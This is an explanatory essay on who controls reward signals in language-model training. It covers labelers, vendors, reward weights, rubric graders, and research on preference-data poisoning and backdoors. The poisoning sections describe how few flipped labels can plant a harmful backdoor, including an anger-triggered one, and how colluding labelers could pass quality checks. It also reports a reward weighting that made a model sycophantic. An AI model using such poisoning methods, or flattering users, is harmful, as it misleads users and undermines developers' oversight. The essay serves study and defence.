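# Who controls the reward signal in deployed AI systems, and who gains from controlling it

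## How a reward signal is made and who can change it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system tries an action and receives a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first, the thermostat switches the heater on and off roughly at random. After many trials, it heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone because that earned points. If someone had written 80 into the reward instead of 70, the same procedure would have trained the thermostat to keep the room at 80 without producing an error message.

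Companies that build chatbots and software agents use reinforcement learning to further train language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a single number, and the training program shifts the model toward the responses with higher numbers. In textbook reinforcement learning the reward is a fixed part of the environment, but Lambert points out that developers of language models usually build it themselves, which gives them much more control over the result. Building the reward also puts people, contracts, files and settings between the system's purpose and the number it trains on, and that whole path is called the reward channel.

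Controlling the reward gives only limited control of the system. Clay and colleagues tried to train several models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding them only when the whole quotation appeared. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after some 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did, because it produced the quotation too rarely to be rewarded often. Partial credit for near misses can get around this, and they found that it can teach behavior the original model almost never shows. Someone who wanted to train a system to do something strange would therefore need either a model that already does it occasionally or a reward that gives credit for small steps.

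### From instructions to a trained model

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a model that can only continue text and train it on example questions and answers so that it replies to requests. They then collect human judgments, train a second model to imitate those judgments, and use the second model to score the first. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method became the template around the launch of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples for the initial training, 100,000 comparisons to train the second model, and another 100,000 prompts for the scoring stage, according to Lambert's rounded figures.

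A developer and a data vendor (a company that recruits workers and sells their judgments) first agree on written instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities. A labeler, someone who rates outputs for pay, then reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This choice is stored as a preference label, which records only which answer the labeler preferred, and both answers may be wrong. Labelers often mark how strong the preference is, but developers commonly discard that rating and keep only the choice.

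The labels go into a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, written r. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a labeler would choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction because, as Lambert shows, only the difference counts. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and nobody can tell from a single score whether it reflects labelers' preferences.

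Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices the labelers made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice, and the derivative of this penalty determines how strongly the label changes the gap between the scores. In the example above, a new label for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73, so a label that contradicts the reward model moves it almost three times as far as one that agrees. The two effects balance when about 73% of labels favor A. This is how training should work when labelers are honest, but dishonest labels move the reward model just as far.

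*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) puts the agreement between people and reward models in earlier studies at roughly 60 to 75%. When a reward model disagrees with people in at least a quarter of cases without any tampering, a small deliberate bias is hard to tell from ordinary noise.

In the last stage the language model, which the literature calls the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high scorers more likely. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

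objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is a statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the developer chooses β. The smaller β is, the more the reward can change the model. The labelers are no longer involved at this stage, so the reward model scores responses in their place, on prompts that none of them saw.

### Rewards without a separate reward model

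Some developers skip the reward model. The best-known method for doing this, Direct Preference Optimization, keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score r with the logarithm of how many times more likely the language model has become to write the answer since the start of this training. The labels then train the language model directly, which leaves no separate reward model for anyone to tamper with or test.

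When a task has a checkable answer, a program can score it by comparing a mathematical result with an answer key or running tests on a piece of code. A training environment packages a simulated task with such a check. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, trains a model on about a million preference pairs, then applies rewards of this kind to about 10,000 prompts. For tasks scored this way, preferences matter less, and control over the reward shifts to whoever writes the answer key or the tests.

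Developers increasingly use an AI model as a grader for work that no simple check can settle, such as a research report. The grader scores outputs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes dropping conventional reward models. For hard-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek instead uses rubric-guided data, and the model being trained also acts as the judge.

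Laboratory evidence suggests that training pulls a model toward what it has learned its grader rewards. OpenAI researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders rewarded one coding style while European law required another, and a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. They repeated this at several points in a reinforcement learning run of o3 and compared the code that the copies wrote. As the run went on, the code increasingly followed the style that graders rewarded in the documents.

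### Adding the signals together

A modern training run seldom has one reward. Accuracy, safety, style, length and user approval may each produce a score, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the standard way of merging them: multiply each by a weight and add. With two signals this is

R = r1 + w·r2

where w is the reward weight on the second signal. Take an invented case in which r1 measures accuracy and r2 measures how much users like the answer. A candid answer scores (1.0, 0.2). A flattering one scores (0.7, 0.9). Their totals are 1.0 + 0.2w and 0.7 + 0.9w, and they are equal when 0.7w = 0.3, at w ≈ 0.43. With w at 0.4 the candid answer wins by 1.08 to 1.06. With w at 0.5 the flattering answer wins by 1.15 to 1.10, and training starts to favor flattery.

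Every label in the example is honest and both scores are accurate, but whoever sets w still decides the result without changing either. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the "set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior" of the finished model. The company wrote it after a GPT-4o update in which a new user-feedback signal probably helped weaken the main one.

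Published weights look much like the invented ones. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a reward that gives the rubric score a weight of 0.5, format and citations 0.2 each, and use of search 0.1. Rubrics often contain their own weights too. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), a criterion counts 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 depending on its severity label, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini judges whether the answer meets it. The person who assigns the severity labels can therefore influence the reward, and so, at least in principle, can the company that supplies the judge.

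Adjusting a reward's weight gives less precise control than the arithmetic suggests. *GDPO* (2026) tried weights from 1.0 down to 0.25 on a reward for short answers, alongside a reward for correct ones. Lowering the weight did not reliably make the model put correctness first, because brevity was much easier to achieve. The experiments also tested a rewritten length reward. Correlation between rewards causes a different distortion. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that when two rewards tend to rise and fall together, the variation they share counts twice. The weights a manager approves can therefore differ from the ones that take effect. By the paper's formula, two rewards with a correlation of 0.6 and chosen weights of 1 and 0.4 behave like independent signals with weights of about 1.08 and 0.70.

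Adding one term to a reward signal can erase the accuracy gained from training. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on a benchmark from 22.8 to 24.6. When the experimenters added a penalty for long reasoning, accuracy was 20.91, lower than before reinforcement learning.

A reward signal can change a model's behavior outside the setting it was designed for. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the clearest documented case, a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that began with a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored outputs with the creature words above outputs without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions also rose at nearly the same relative rate in training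 samples that did not use the personality, probably because later training reused the model's own outputs as examples. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the habit too. Nobody intended this, but it suggests that someone could deliberately use a minor signal to influence a whole product, and that the effect could persist after the signal was removed.

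### The points of access

The table lists the places where a person can change what the system learns. The middle column shows who usually controls each one, but companies publish little about their internal arrangements, so it will be wrong for some firms. The last column lists possibilities that follow from the mechanics above, whether or not anyone has used them.

| Point of access | Who usually holds it | What a change there could do |
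|---|---|---|
| Writing the labelers' instructions | Developer's staff, together with the data vendor | Redefine a good answer for every labeler, with no false label anywhere |
| Labeling | Labelers, often through a vendor | Tilt the reward model on the kinds of prompt those labelers see |
| Reviewing labels | Vendor's quality staff, developer's data team | Let bad labels through, or discard honest ones as errors |
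| Supplying prompts, data and training environments | Data vendors, developer's data team | Decide which situations the training covers and what passes a test |
| Logging user feedback | Product and engineering teams; users provide the reactions | Decide which reactions count, and whose |
| Writing graders and rubrics | Research staff; sometimes an outside supplier of the grading model | Change the score of every output of a certain kind at once |
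| Setting reward weights and the drift penalty | Training engineers and their managers | Reverse which answer wins while all labels and scores stay the same |
| Approving release | Evaluation and safety staff, executives | Ship a skewed model, or stop it |

Lower rows of the table involve fewer people, and each decision has a wider effect. A single labeler contributes a small share of the comparisons, while an engineer with permission to edit a configuration file can change w for all of them.

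An insider is an employee, contractor or executive with legitimate access to part of the reward channel. Insider manipulation means using that access to steer the signal toward an end the organization has not approved. An example is raising w from 0.4 to 0.5 to make a product more flattering and recording the change as routine tuning. Capture is a broader term for lasting control of a reward channel by a party whose interests differ from those the system is said to serve. It need not be secret or illegal. An owner who openly tunes a supposedly neutral adviser to favor the owner's other businesses has captured its reward channel, even if every employee involved followed instructions.

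Separation of duties, the classic defense against insiders, divides a sensitive process so that no one person can both make a change and approve or conceal it. In a bank, for instance, one clerk enters a large payment and another releases it. In the example, the engineer who proposes a new w could not also sign off the evaluation of the resulting model or edit the log of the change. The log matters because people cannot determine the motive for a change from the model alone. A weight of 0.5 produces the same flattery whether someone chose it out of greed or by mistake. The defense is weaker against capture by an owner, who can usually appoint both the person who makes a change and the person who approves it.

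### Feeds, and what outsiders can inspect

A typical recommender, the kind of system that decides what people see online, predicts how likely a user is to click on, like or reply to each post, combines the predictions into a score, and sorts the posts by it. Many of these systems are not reinforcement learners in the strict sense and may never learn by trial and error, but the question of control is nearly the same because someone still chooses which reactions count and how much. Outsiders have trouble finding out what was chosen, even when a company publishes its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the public code of the social network X depends on ranking models that the release leaves out, along with their learned weights. Without them, outsiders can't tell how the system scores posts or how much a paid verification badge counts.

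In 2023, Lambert and colleagues observed that developers had rarely released the reward models used to train chatbots or evaluated them rigorously. They noted that anyone can probe a finished chatbot for faults, but not the private reward model used to train it, which may also train the next chatbot. Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a newsletter article from the same year, asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward models.

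Researchers can now download reward models and compare them on public benchmarks, the first of which was RewardBench. A few projects, such as OLMo and Apertus, release their training data and recipes along with the finished model, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) aims for a training run that outsiders can verify from start to finish. But most people use other systems. *OPEN-1B* places GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in a closed tier, strictly controlled by the companies that make them, and developers who publish only the final weights in an intermediate tier. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, even open models have not been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

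The 2023 complaint still holds for the leading commercial systems, and the move to AI graders has changed what an inspector would need to ask for. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, often only partly documented. DeepSeek's published weights may reveal little about how answers were graded during training. The company trained more than ten specialist models and then trained a single student model to imitate them, so the weights that did the grading are not those of the final model. An outside examiner would need the rubrics, the specialist models and the reward weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on leading developers, includes deep and secure access to non-public information in its definition of an audit.

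## Paid labelers: what one person or a small group can change

Few outsiders can inspect a commercial reward channel, but tens of thousands of temporary workers contribute judgments to one every week. Mercor, a data vendor, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Dzieza (2026), in *You Could Be Next*, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers in the industry and reports that Mercor's customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. A single labeler has almost no influence on most of what a model learns, but on a subject that only a handful of labelers handle, two people acting together could reverse which answers the reward favors.

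### The work in 2025 and 2026

Software does much of the recruiting. A former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya answered questions on camera from an AI interviewer named Melvin, and a few weeks later Mercor emailed her an offer. She had to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler (2026) describes a slower start, with ten applications, 20 unpaid hours of tests and another AI interviewer before her first contract at $52 an hour. Neither account mentions any question about conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a company whose products the labeler might rate.

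Fowler's first task was to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, compare it with a "bible" of instructions, score the chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 and justify the score in writing. Managers asked labelers to copy their justifications word for word from the scoring guidelines. Labelers on other projects make direct comparisons. For example, Business Insider reported that contractors on a Mercor project for Meta, code-named Musen, ranked models against each other.

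A growing share of the work is writing rubrics. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people invented prompts, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed the criteria that defined it. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, compares this to a professor writing a rubric to grade an essay. Writing rubrics gives the individual worker more influence, because one criterion can affect the score of every answer that a model tries for that prompt during training, while a preference label covers only one pair of answers.

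Reviewers can influence even more labels. On a video-captioning project where Fowler worked for five weeks, unseen reviewers graded hundreds of annotators from 1 to 5. Most people scored around 2, and managers threatened to remove those who consistently scored less. The corrections included replacing "red" with "maroon". Managers recruited reviewers from the top scorers and gave them no raise. A reviewer in that position can change what many people submit without writing any labels, because the annotators soon learn which answers keep them employed.

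Vendors watch the workers closely. A program called Insightful tracked one of Dzieza's interviewees to the second and prompted him to confirm he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) describes a program that treated mouse movement as a sign of work, so anyone who sat still to read risked a score below 65% and restricted access to tasks. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about tracking and identity checks at Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI. Scale AI rejected the allegations, and regulators had not established any wrongdoing when Popular AI (2026) published *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. Monitoring that records who was at the keyboard and for how long can't show whether that person believed the answer they marked as better.

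Pay varies widely. In November 2025 Mercor closed Musen, which paid $21 an hour, and invited its workers to do what they recognized as the same job for $16. Fowler later earned $70 an hour as an "expert", and a friend earned $150 evaluating scripts for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys by October 2026. Mercor's total payments give a better idea of ordinary earnings. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each. Many work part-time; Fortune (2026) describes contractors who log 10 hours a week and others who log 40 or more.

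Managers usually refer to the buyer only as "the client", and contracts forbid workers who learn its name from telling even their colleagues. The exceptions are mostly cases where the developer hires directly. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one journalist describes correcting Grok for xAI and another describes labeling AI-generated videos for Meta. Secrecy makes it harder for a labeler to target a particular company's model, but the labeler can still see the subject of the prompt. Somebody who wants chatbots in general to speak well of a drug or a government doesn't need to know which chatbot is being trained.

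### Why labels go wrong

Carelessness is the best-documented cause. Some of Salomons's tasks had timers, and the system reassigned the work if a labeler ran over. Salomons rushed those tasks, and stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching video because they lowered the productivity score no matter how well the work was done. Such rules give the most careful labelers a reason to avoid tasks that need close attention.

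Time pressure also pushes labelers toward using AI, which the vendors forbid. When managers cut a retail specialist's allowance for one kind of task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help with a prompt meant to defeat them. She then had another chatbot make it sound more human. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that multiple OpenAI contractors lost their work for similar shortcuts. Agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI use, according to internal documents described in *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

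Labels copied from a chatbot can do more damage than random ones. Suppose that 75% of careful labelers would prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of the labels come from people who click at random, A's share falls to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%, and the reward model learns the same preference slightly less strongly. If that fifth comes from people who all copy one chatbot's choice, and it chooses B, A's share falls to 60%. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but copied ones, without any planning, all shift the result in the same direction, much as a coordinated group's labels would.

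Honest disagreement is harder to call an error. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes a team of about 40 contractors whom the company had screened, trained and given common instructions. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a separate group that had supplied none of the training labels agreed on about 77%. Some of the disagreement comes from real differences of opinion, such as how blunt an answer should be. Some comes from poor instructions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, covers unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among their working conditions.

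Deliberate steering means choosing a label for the effect it will have on the model. The workers whom Dzieza, Fowler and Salomons describe hid AI use from their managers, moved the mouse to satisfy the software and worked off the clock. None of them describes marking the worse answer as better to change what a model would say. That is weak evidence that it never happens, since anyone who did it would have good reason to keep quiet, and the label alone wouldn't expose them.

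### One dishonest person in a pool of 500

An invented example shows how much a labeler's influence depends on the subject. A vendor has 500 labelers who each judge 200 comparisons, for 100,000 in all. An honest labeler has a 75% chance of choosing answer A on each comparison, but one labeler always chooses B.

That person supplies 0.2% of the labels and lowers A's share from 75% to 74.85%. The gap between the two scores falls from 1.099 to 1.091 under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference no user could notice. To make the reward model prefer B, dishonest labelers would have to supply just over a third of the labels, which would take 167 people. At exactly a third, A's share would be 75% of the remaining two-thirds, or half.

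Now suppose that 100 of the comparisons concern a rare disease, and the vendor sends them to the four people in the pool who know something about it, 25 to each. One dishonest specialist lowers A's share on this subject to 56% and the score gap to 0.25. Two lower the share to 37.5% and the gap to −0.51, so the reward model prefers B. Since honest specialists would have chosen B a quarter of the time anyway, the pair have changed only 37 or 38 labels, less than 0.04% of the dataset. A check of the reward model's accuracy on a random sample of comparisons would almost certainly miss the change.

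The calculation exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a reward model doesn't learn each subject separately, and honest labels on neighboring diseases would pull its scores back toward A. But it also assumes that labelers take whatever the vendor sends them, and many can choose. To keep getting work, Fowler scrolled through thousands of videos for the difficult ones that nobody else wanted. A specialist who wanted to tilt the results could choose tasks the same way and label far more than a quarter of the comparisons on one subject. Contested subjects are also easier to tilt. If honest labelers split 60 to 40, a sixth of the labels is enough to reverse the result, instead of a third.

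### The early poisoning experiments

Researchers began testing attacks like these on real language models in 2023 and 2024. Rando and Tramèr altered preference data so that harmful answers counted as preferred whenever the prompt contained a secret word. This created a backdoor, a behavior that a model shows only when a trigger is present. Corrupting about 0.5% of the data was enough to mislead the reward model, but getting the backdoor into the finished language model took about 5%. RankPoison flipped labels to make a model write longer answers. Best-of-Venom added false comparisons that led models to mention a chosen person or company favorably or unfavorably. PoisonBench compared many models and found that larger ones were not reliably more resistant.

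*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of poisoned data in much of this earlier work at 1 to 5%. In the invented pool above, that would mean 5 to 25 people falsifying all their work. That would be a large conspiracy for a labeling team, but not for a vendor that hires thousands of strangers through automated interviews.

Ordinary users hardly ever type the secret word, which limits those attacks in practice. Dutta and colleagues therefore built a backdoor triggered by a user's anger. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 4,700 varied expressions of anger for training, selected representative ones, attached them to violent requests and marked the harmful answers as preferred. The trained model gave harmful answers when a violent request came with anger, including angry phrasings absent from the training data, and otherwise behaved normally. The backdoor generalized better than those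 built on fixed phrases, and the defenses they tried mostly failed to expose it. The attacker in this experiment could alter only a small part of the data and knew nothing about the model's internals or training settings.

### The fewest labels an attacker must flip

A labeler who sees a prompt and two answers, and can only choose between them, can't attach angry text to the prompt. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study this kind of labeler in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. They ask how few labels the attacker needs to flip to produce a given reward model.

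A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. When the features are fixed, the labels affect the trained weights only through certain totals. In an invented reward model whose only feature is length, flipping three labels toward the longer answer, on pairs that differ by 100 words each, adds 300 to the total. Flipping one label on a pair that differs by 300 words adds the same amount. The two attacks produce identical reward models, but the second requires a third as many flipped labels.

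With many features, the attacker looks for the smallest set of changes that gives the same totals as a cruder attack:

minimize ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

Here θ_O holds the original probability of each label, θ_A holds the probabilities under the crude attack, ζ is the smaller set of changes, and Φ holds the difference in features for every pair. A further constraint keeps all the probabilities between 0 and 1. Standard software solves this quickly, so anyone with a working label-flipping attack can reduce the changes it needs. The reduction is greatest when the dataset is large compared with the number of features, because many different sets of label changes then produce the same totals.

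Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, examine the same problem for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. In the earlier example of answers that score 2 and 1, changing one label from A to B shifts the pressure on the model by 0.27 + 0.73 = 1. The two strengths add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so an attacker can work out the effect of a flip in advance, without knowing how far training has got. For a simplified class of models, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum:

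number of flips ≥ (‖g‖ − ε) / 2β

The quantity g measures how strongly the honest data would push the model away from the attacker's target, ε is the distance from that target the attacker will accept, and β is the same drift setting as before. With invented values of 10 for ‖g‖, 2 for ε and 0.1 for β, an attack needs at least 40 flips to work.

The bound is also useful to defenders. An attacker can flip only existing comparisons, and for some targets no combination of flips produces the required change. Yang and colleagues give conditions under which no attack within a given number of flips can succeed, and show that deciding whether such an attack exists is computationally hard in general. They tested their two attack methods on synthetic data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where success depended heavily on how similar the available comparisons were to one another.

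Which labels are changed matters as much as how many. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models built on Llama-3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 comparisons. They identified features in the trained models associated with safety, such as content that promotes harm, and ranked the comparisons by how strongly each one reinforced safe behavior. The original reward models scored 92.3 and 94.9 on a public safety benchmark. Flipping a small portion of the highest-ranked comparisons lowered the safety score substantially but barely changed the score for ordinary chat, so a developer who checked only the chat score would have missed the problem.

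### Attacks spread over several stages

A modern model is trained in several stages, often with data from different suppliers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker poisons more than one stage, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The first stage trained each model on 24,500 example answers, 4,500 of which were refusals of harmful requests. The attacker added a fixed phrase to some of those requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference stage, which used either DPO or a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, the attacker reversed some of the labels on prompts containing the phrase.

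The table shows how often the models then answered harmful questions that included the phrase. The results for preference labels alone, and for refusals combined with DPO labels, come from the smallest model.

| Data the attacker altered | Harmful answers when the phrase appeared |
|---|---|
| 2% of refusals, tested before the preference stage | More than 90% |
| 0.5% of refusals before honest DPO, or 2% before honest reinforcement learning | Near zero |
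| DPO labels only | 100% with 2% of labels altered, fewer below that |
| Reward-model labels only | No meaningful effect, even with 5% altered |
| 0.5% of refusals and up to 1% of DPO labels | Near 100% |
| 2% of refusals and 5% of reward-model labels | The backdoor works again |

About 22 examples, half a percent of the refusals, created a backdoor. Honest preference training appeared to remove it, but a few false labels at the next stage brought it back. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training had switched the behavior off without erasing it. A developer who tested each dataset separately would have judged most of these attacks harmless.

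The same kind of labeler can contribute to both stages. Katya's colleagues wrote prompts and ideal answers as well as criteria, so they could have inserted a phrase and supplied the harmful answer to go with it, which someone who only compares answers could not do.

The experiments generally give the attacker more access than a labeler has. Kusaka and colleagues assume access to the whole labeled dataset. Yang and colleagues' method chooses among all the comparisons, and Shi and colleagues' ranking also requires a trained reward model. A labeler sees only their own queue. Data staff at a vendor or developer are more likely to be able to carry out these attacks as designed, although a labeler who roughly knows which comparisons matter could carry out a less effective version. The models were also small and open, with 8 billion parameters or fewer in the tests by Sanderson and Shi and their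 colleagues. Leading commercial models are much larger and go through more training, and these results don't show what share of labels would be enough to change one.

### Labelers who want the model to suit them

A labeler can distort the result without being hostile. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) considers people who want the finished model to match their own tastes and are willing to misreport those tastes to get it. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting.

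When a developer averages labelers' answers, one labeler can gain by exaggerating. Suppose ten labelers report how blunt a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 20, and the developer uses the mean. Nine want 5 and say so, but the tenth wants 6. If the tenth answers honestly, the mean is 5.1. If the tenth answers 15 instead, the mean is (45 + 15) / 10 = 6, which is what that person wanted. With the median, the middle value, the result would be 5 in either case.

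Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods of learning from human feedback are not strategyproof, including recent ones designed to accommodate people with different preferences. They also prove that, in the worst case, there is no limit to the loss of social welfare (the combined benefit to everyone) that one strategic labeler can cause through false reports. This is compatible with the pool of 500, where one person hardly mattered, because the theorem is about the worst case and the pool was an ordinary one.

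With k labelers, any strategyproof method must in the worst case do k times worse than the best possible policy. The simplest strategyproof method lets one chosen labeler decide everything. That labeler has no reason to lie, and the others have no influence. Suppose there are ten labelers and two possible models. The first model gives the chosen labeler a benefit of 1 and everyone else nothing. The second gives the chosen labeler 0.99 and each of the others 1. The chosen labeler picks the first, for a total benefit of 1, when the second would have given 9.99. More sophisticated methods do better in many situations, but according to the theorem none of them can rule out a loss on this scale.

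Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. In outline, it estimates a reward separately from each labeler's reports, takes the median of these estimates and adjusts cautiously for uncertainty. If the data cover the possible policies well enough, the method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of labelers and samples grow. It is reasonable to expect these conditions for common subjects, but not for rare ones. If a subject has only four specialist labelers and two of them give the same false reports, the median falls somewhere between the honest pair's estimates and the dishonest pair's.

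### Checks on labels, and how colluders pass them

Known-answer questions are the simplest defense. The vendor mixes in comparisons whose correct answer it has already settled, and removes people who get too many wrong. With 20 such questions and a pass mark of 16, someone clicking at random has about a 0.6% chance of passing, while a careful labeler who agrees with the answer key 90% of the time passes about 96% of the time. The test works well against carelessness, but a labeler who lies only about one rare disease will pass easily, because nearly all the questions are about something else. Colluders can also compare notes and learn to recognize the questions the vendor reuses. On contested subjects, where the fewest false labels are needed, there may be no settled answer to test people against.

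A vendor can also give each comparison to several people and keep the majority choice. With three honest labelers who each choose A 75% of the time, the majority chooses A 84% of the time. If one of the three always picks B, this falls to 56%, and if two do, it falls to zero. Two colluders in a pool of 500 with random assignment would land on the same comparison only two or three times in 100,000, so the method works very well there. But if two of the four disease specialists collude and three judge each comparison, both colluders are present half the time. A then wins only 28% of the comparisons, so the vendor still gets the wrong answer after paying for three times as many labels.

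Reliability weighting gives more influence to labelers with a better record. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979, for clinicians who disagreed about patients. It estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of agreement among them, without an answer key. This handles isolated careless workers better than a simple majority vote does, but it can backfire when labelers collude. For example, if two honest specialists each independently choose A 75% of the time and two colluders always choose B, the specialists agree with each other on 62.5% of comparisons and with each colluder on 25%, for an average of 37.5%. Each colluder agrees with the other every time and with each specialist on 25%, for an average of 50%. A weighting scheme that relied on agreement within the subject would therefore rate the colluders as more reliable than the specialists. One that used each person's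 record across all subjects would not favor the colluders, but it would give them full weight as long as they were honest everywhere else. Short contracts make both versions worse, since a labeler who works ten hours a week for two weeks, as Fowler did on one project, leaves very little record to judge.

Consensus rewards pay a bonus when a labeler's answer matches what others said. They discourage careless clicking without needing an answer key. But they encourage labelers to report what they expect others to say, so an honest specialist who knows that the usual view is wrong loses money by saying so. If the bonus depends on matching a randomly chosen colleague, the colluders in the example collect it half the time and the honest specialists 37.5% of the time, so the vendor would pay the colluders extra for coordinating.

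Some countermeasures address collusion directly. Random assignment stops labelers from gathering on one subject, but only if the vendor has enough qualified people to choose from. Another countermeasure is to check for excessive agreement. Each pair of specialists in the example shares 50 comparisons, and the chance that two honest specialists would agree on all 50 is less than one in a billion. Colluders who knew about this test could evade it by disagreeing now and then, which would weaken their influence but not remove it.

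A developer can also inspect the comparisons instead of the people who made them. Shi and colleagues used their safety ranking to discard a small number of the lowest-ranked comparisons, and the retrained reward models scored better on safety. This method doesn't depend on labelers' reputations, so colluders wouldn't benefit from agreeing with each other. It requires features that mark the subject in question, and the developer would have to know which subject to look for. Kusaka and colleagues report that earlier tests of label-flipping found that existing general defenses offered only limited protection.

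Every check that compares one person's labels with another's assumes that two accounts belong to two people. Fowler completed 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months, with account names that varied depending on who was paying, and workers between projects routinely sign up with several vendors at once. A developer that pays a second vendor to label the same data could therefore get the same person's judgment twice. To rule that out, the developer would need to match workers' identities across vendors, using records that belong to the vendors.

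## Data vendors: shared suppliers, conflicts of interest and breaches

A few vendors sell to most of the leading developers at once, and they hold the records that would let a developer match labelers across companies. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market. Unlike a labeler, a vendor's staff may be able to access every label, rubric and test in an order, and often those of the buyer's competitors. The cases that came to light in 2025 and 2026 involve stolen secrets, faked work and a customer that bought almost half of its supplier. None shows a vendor altering labels to change how a model behaves.

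### What a vendor delivers

Data vendors now sell several products besides comparisons of chatbot answers. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, describes orders for whole training environments. In one example, a boss mentions wanting to see someone in Shanghai next week and asks the model to arrange it. The model must identify the person from old messages, find a free time in the calendar and plan the trip. The vendor builds the mailbox, calendar and booking system, makes them respond to the model's actions, and resets them after each attempt.

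A program can check that an email was sent, but not whether a travel plan suits the boss it was made for. Vendors therefore hire experts to write rubrics that list the criteria for a good result. For some tasks a rubric has 40 or 50 criteria, and occasionally more than 100. A criterion that favored one airline would be easy to miss in a list that long. If 100 criteria counted equally, it would be worth only 1% of the total score, but it would decide between two plans that otherwise scored the same.

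The research group Epoch AI puts the price of a realistic copy of a Slack-style workplace at around $300,000, according to Dagher. Exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 硅星人 that vendors design some datasets with a lab for that lab's use and can deliver others to several customers. A biased check in a shared environment would push every buyer's model in the same direction, so comparing those models wouldn't reveal the bias.

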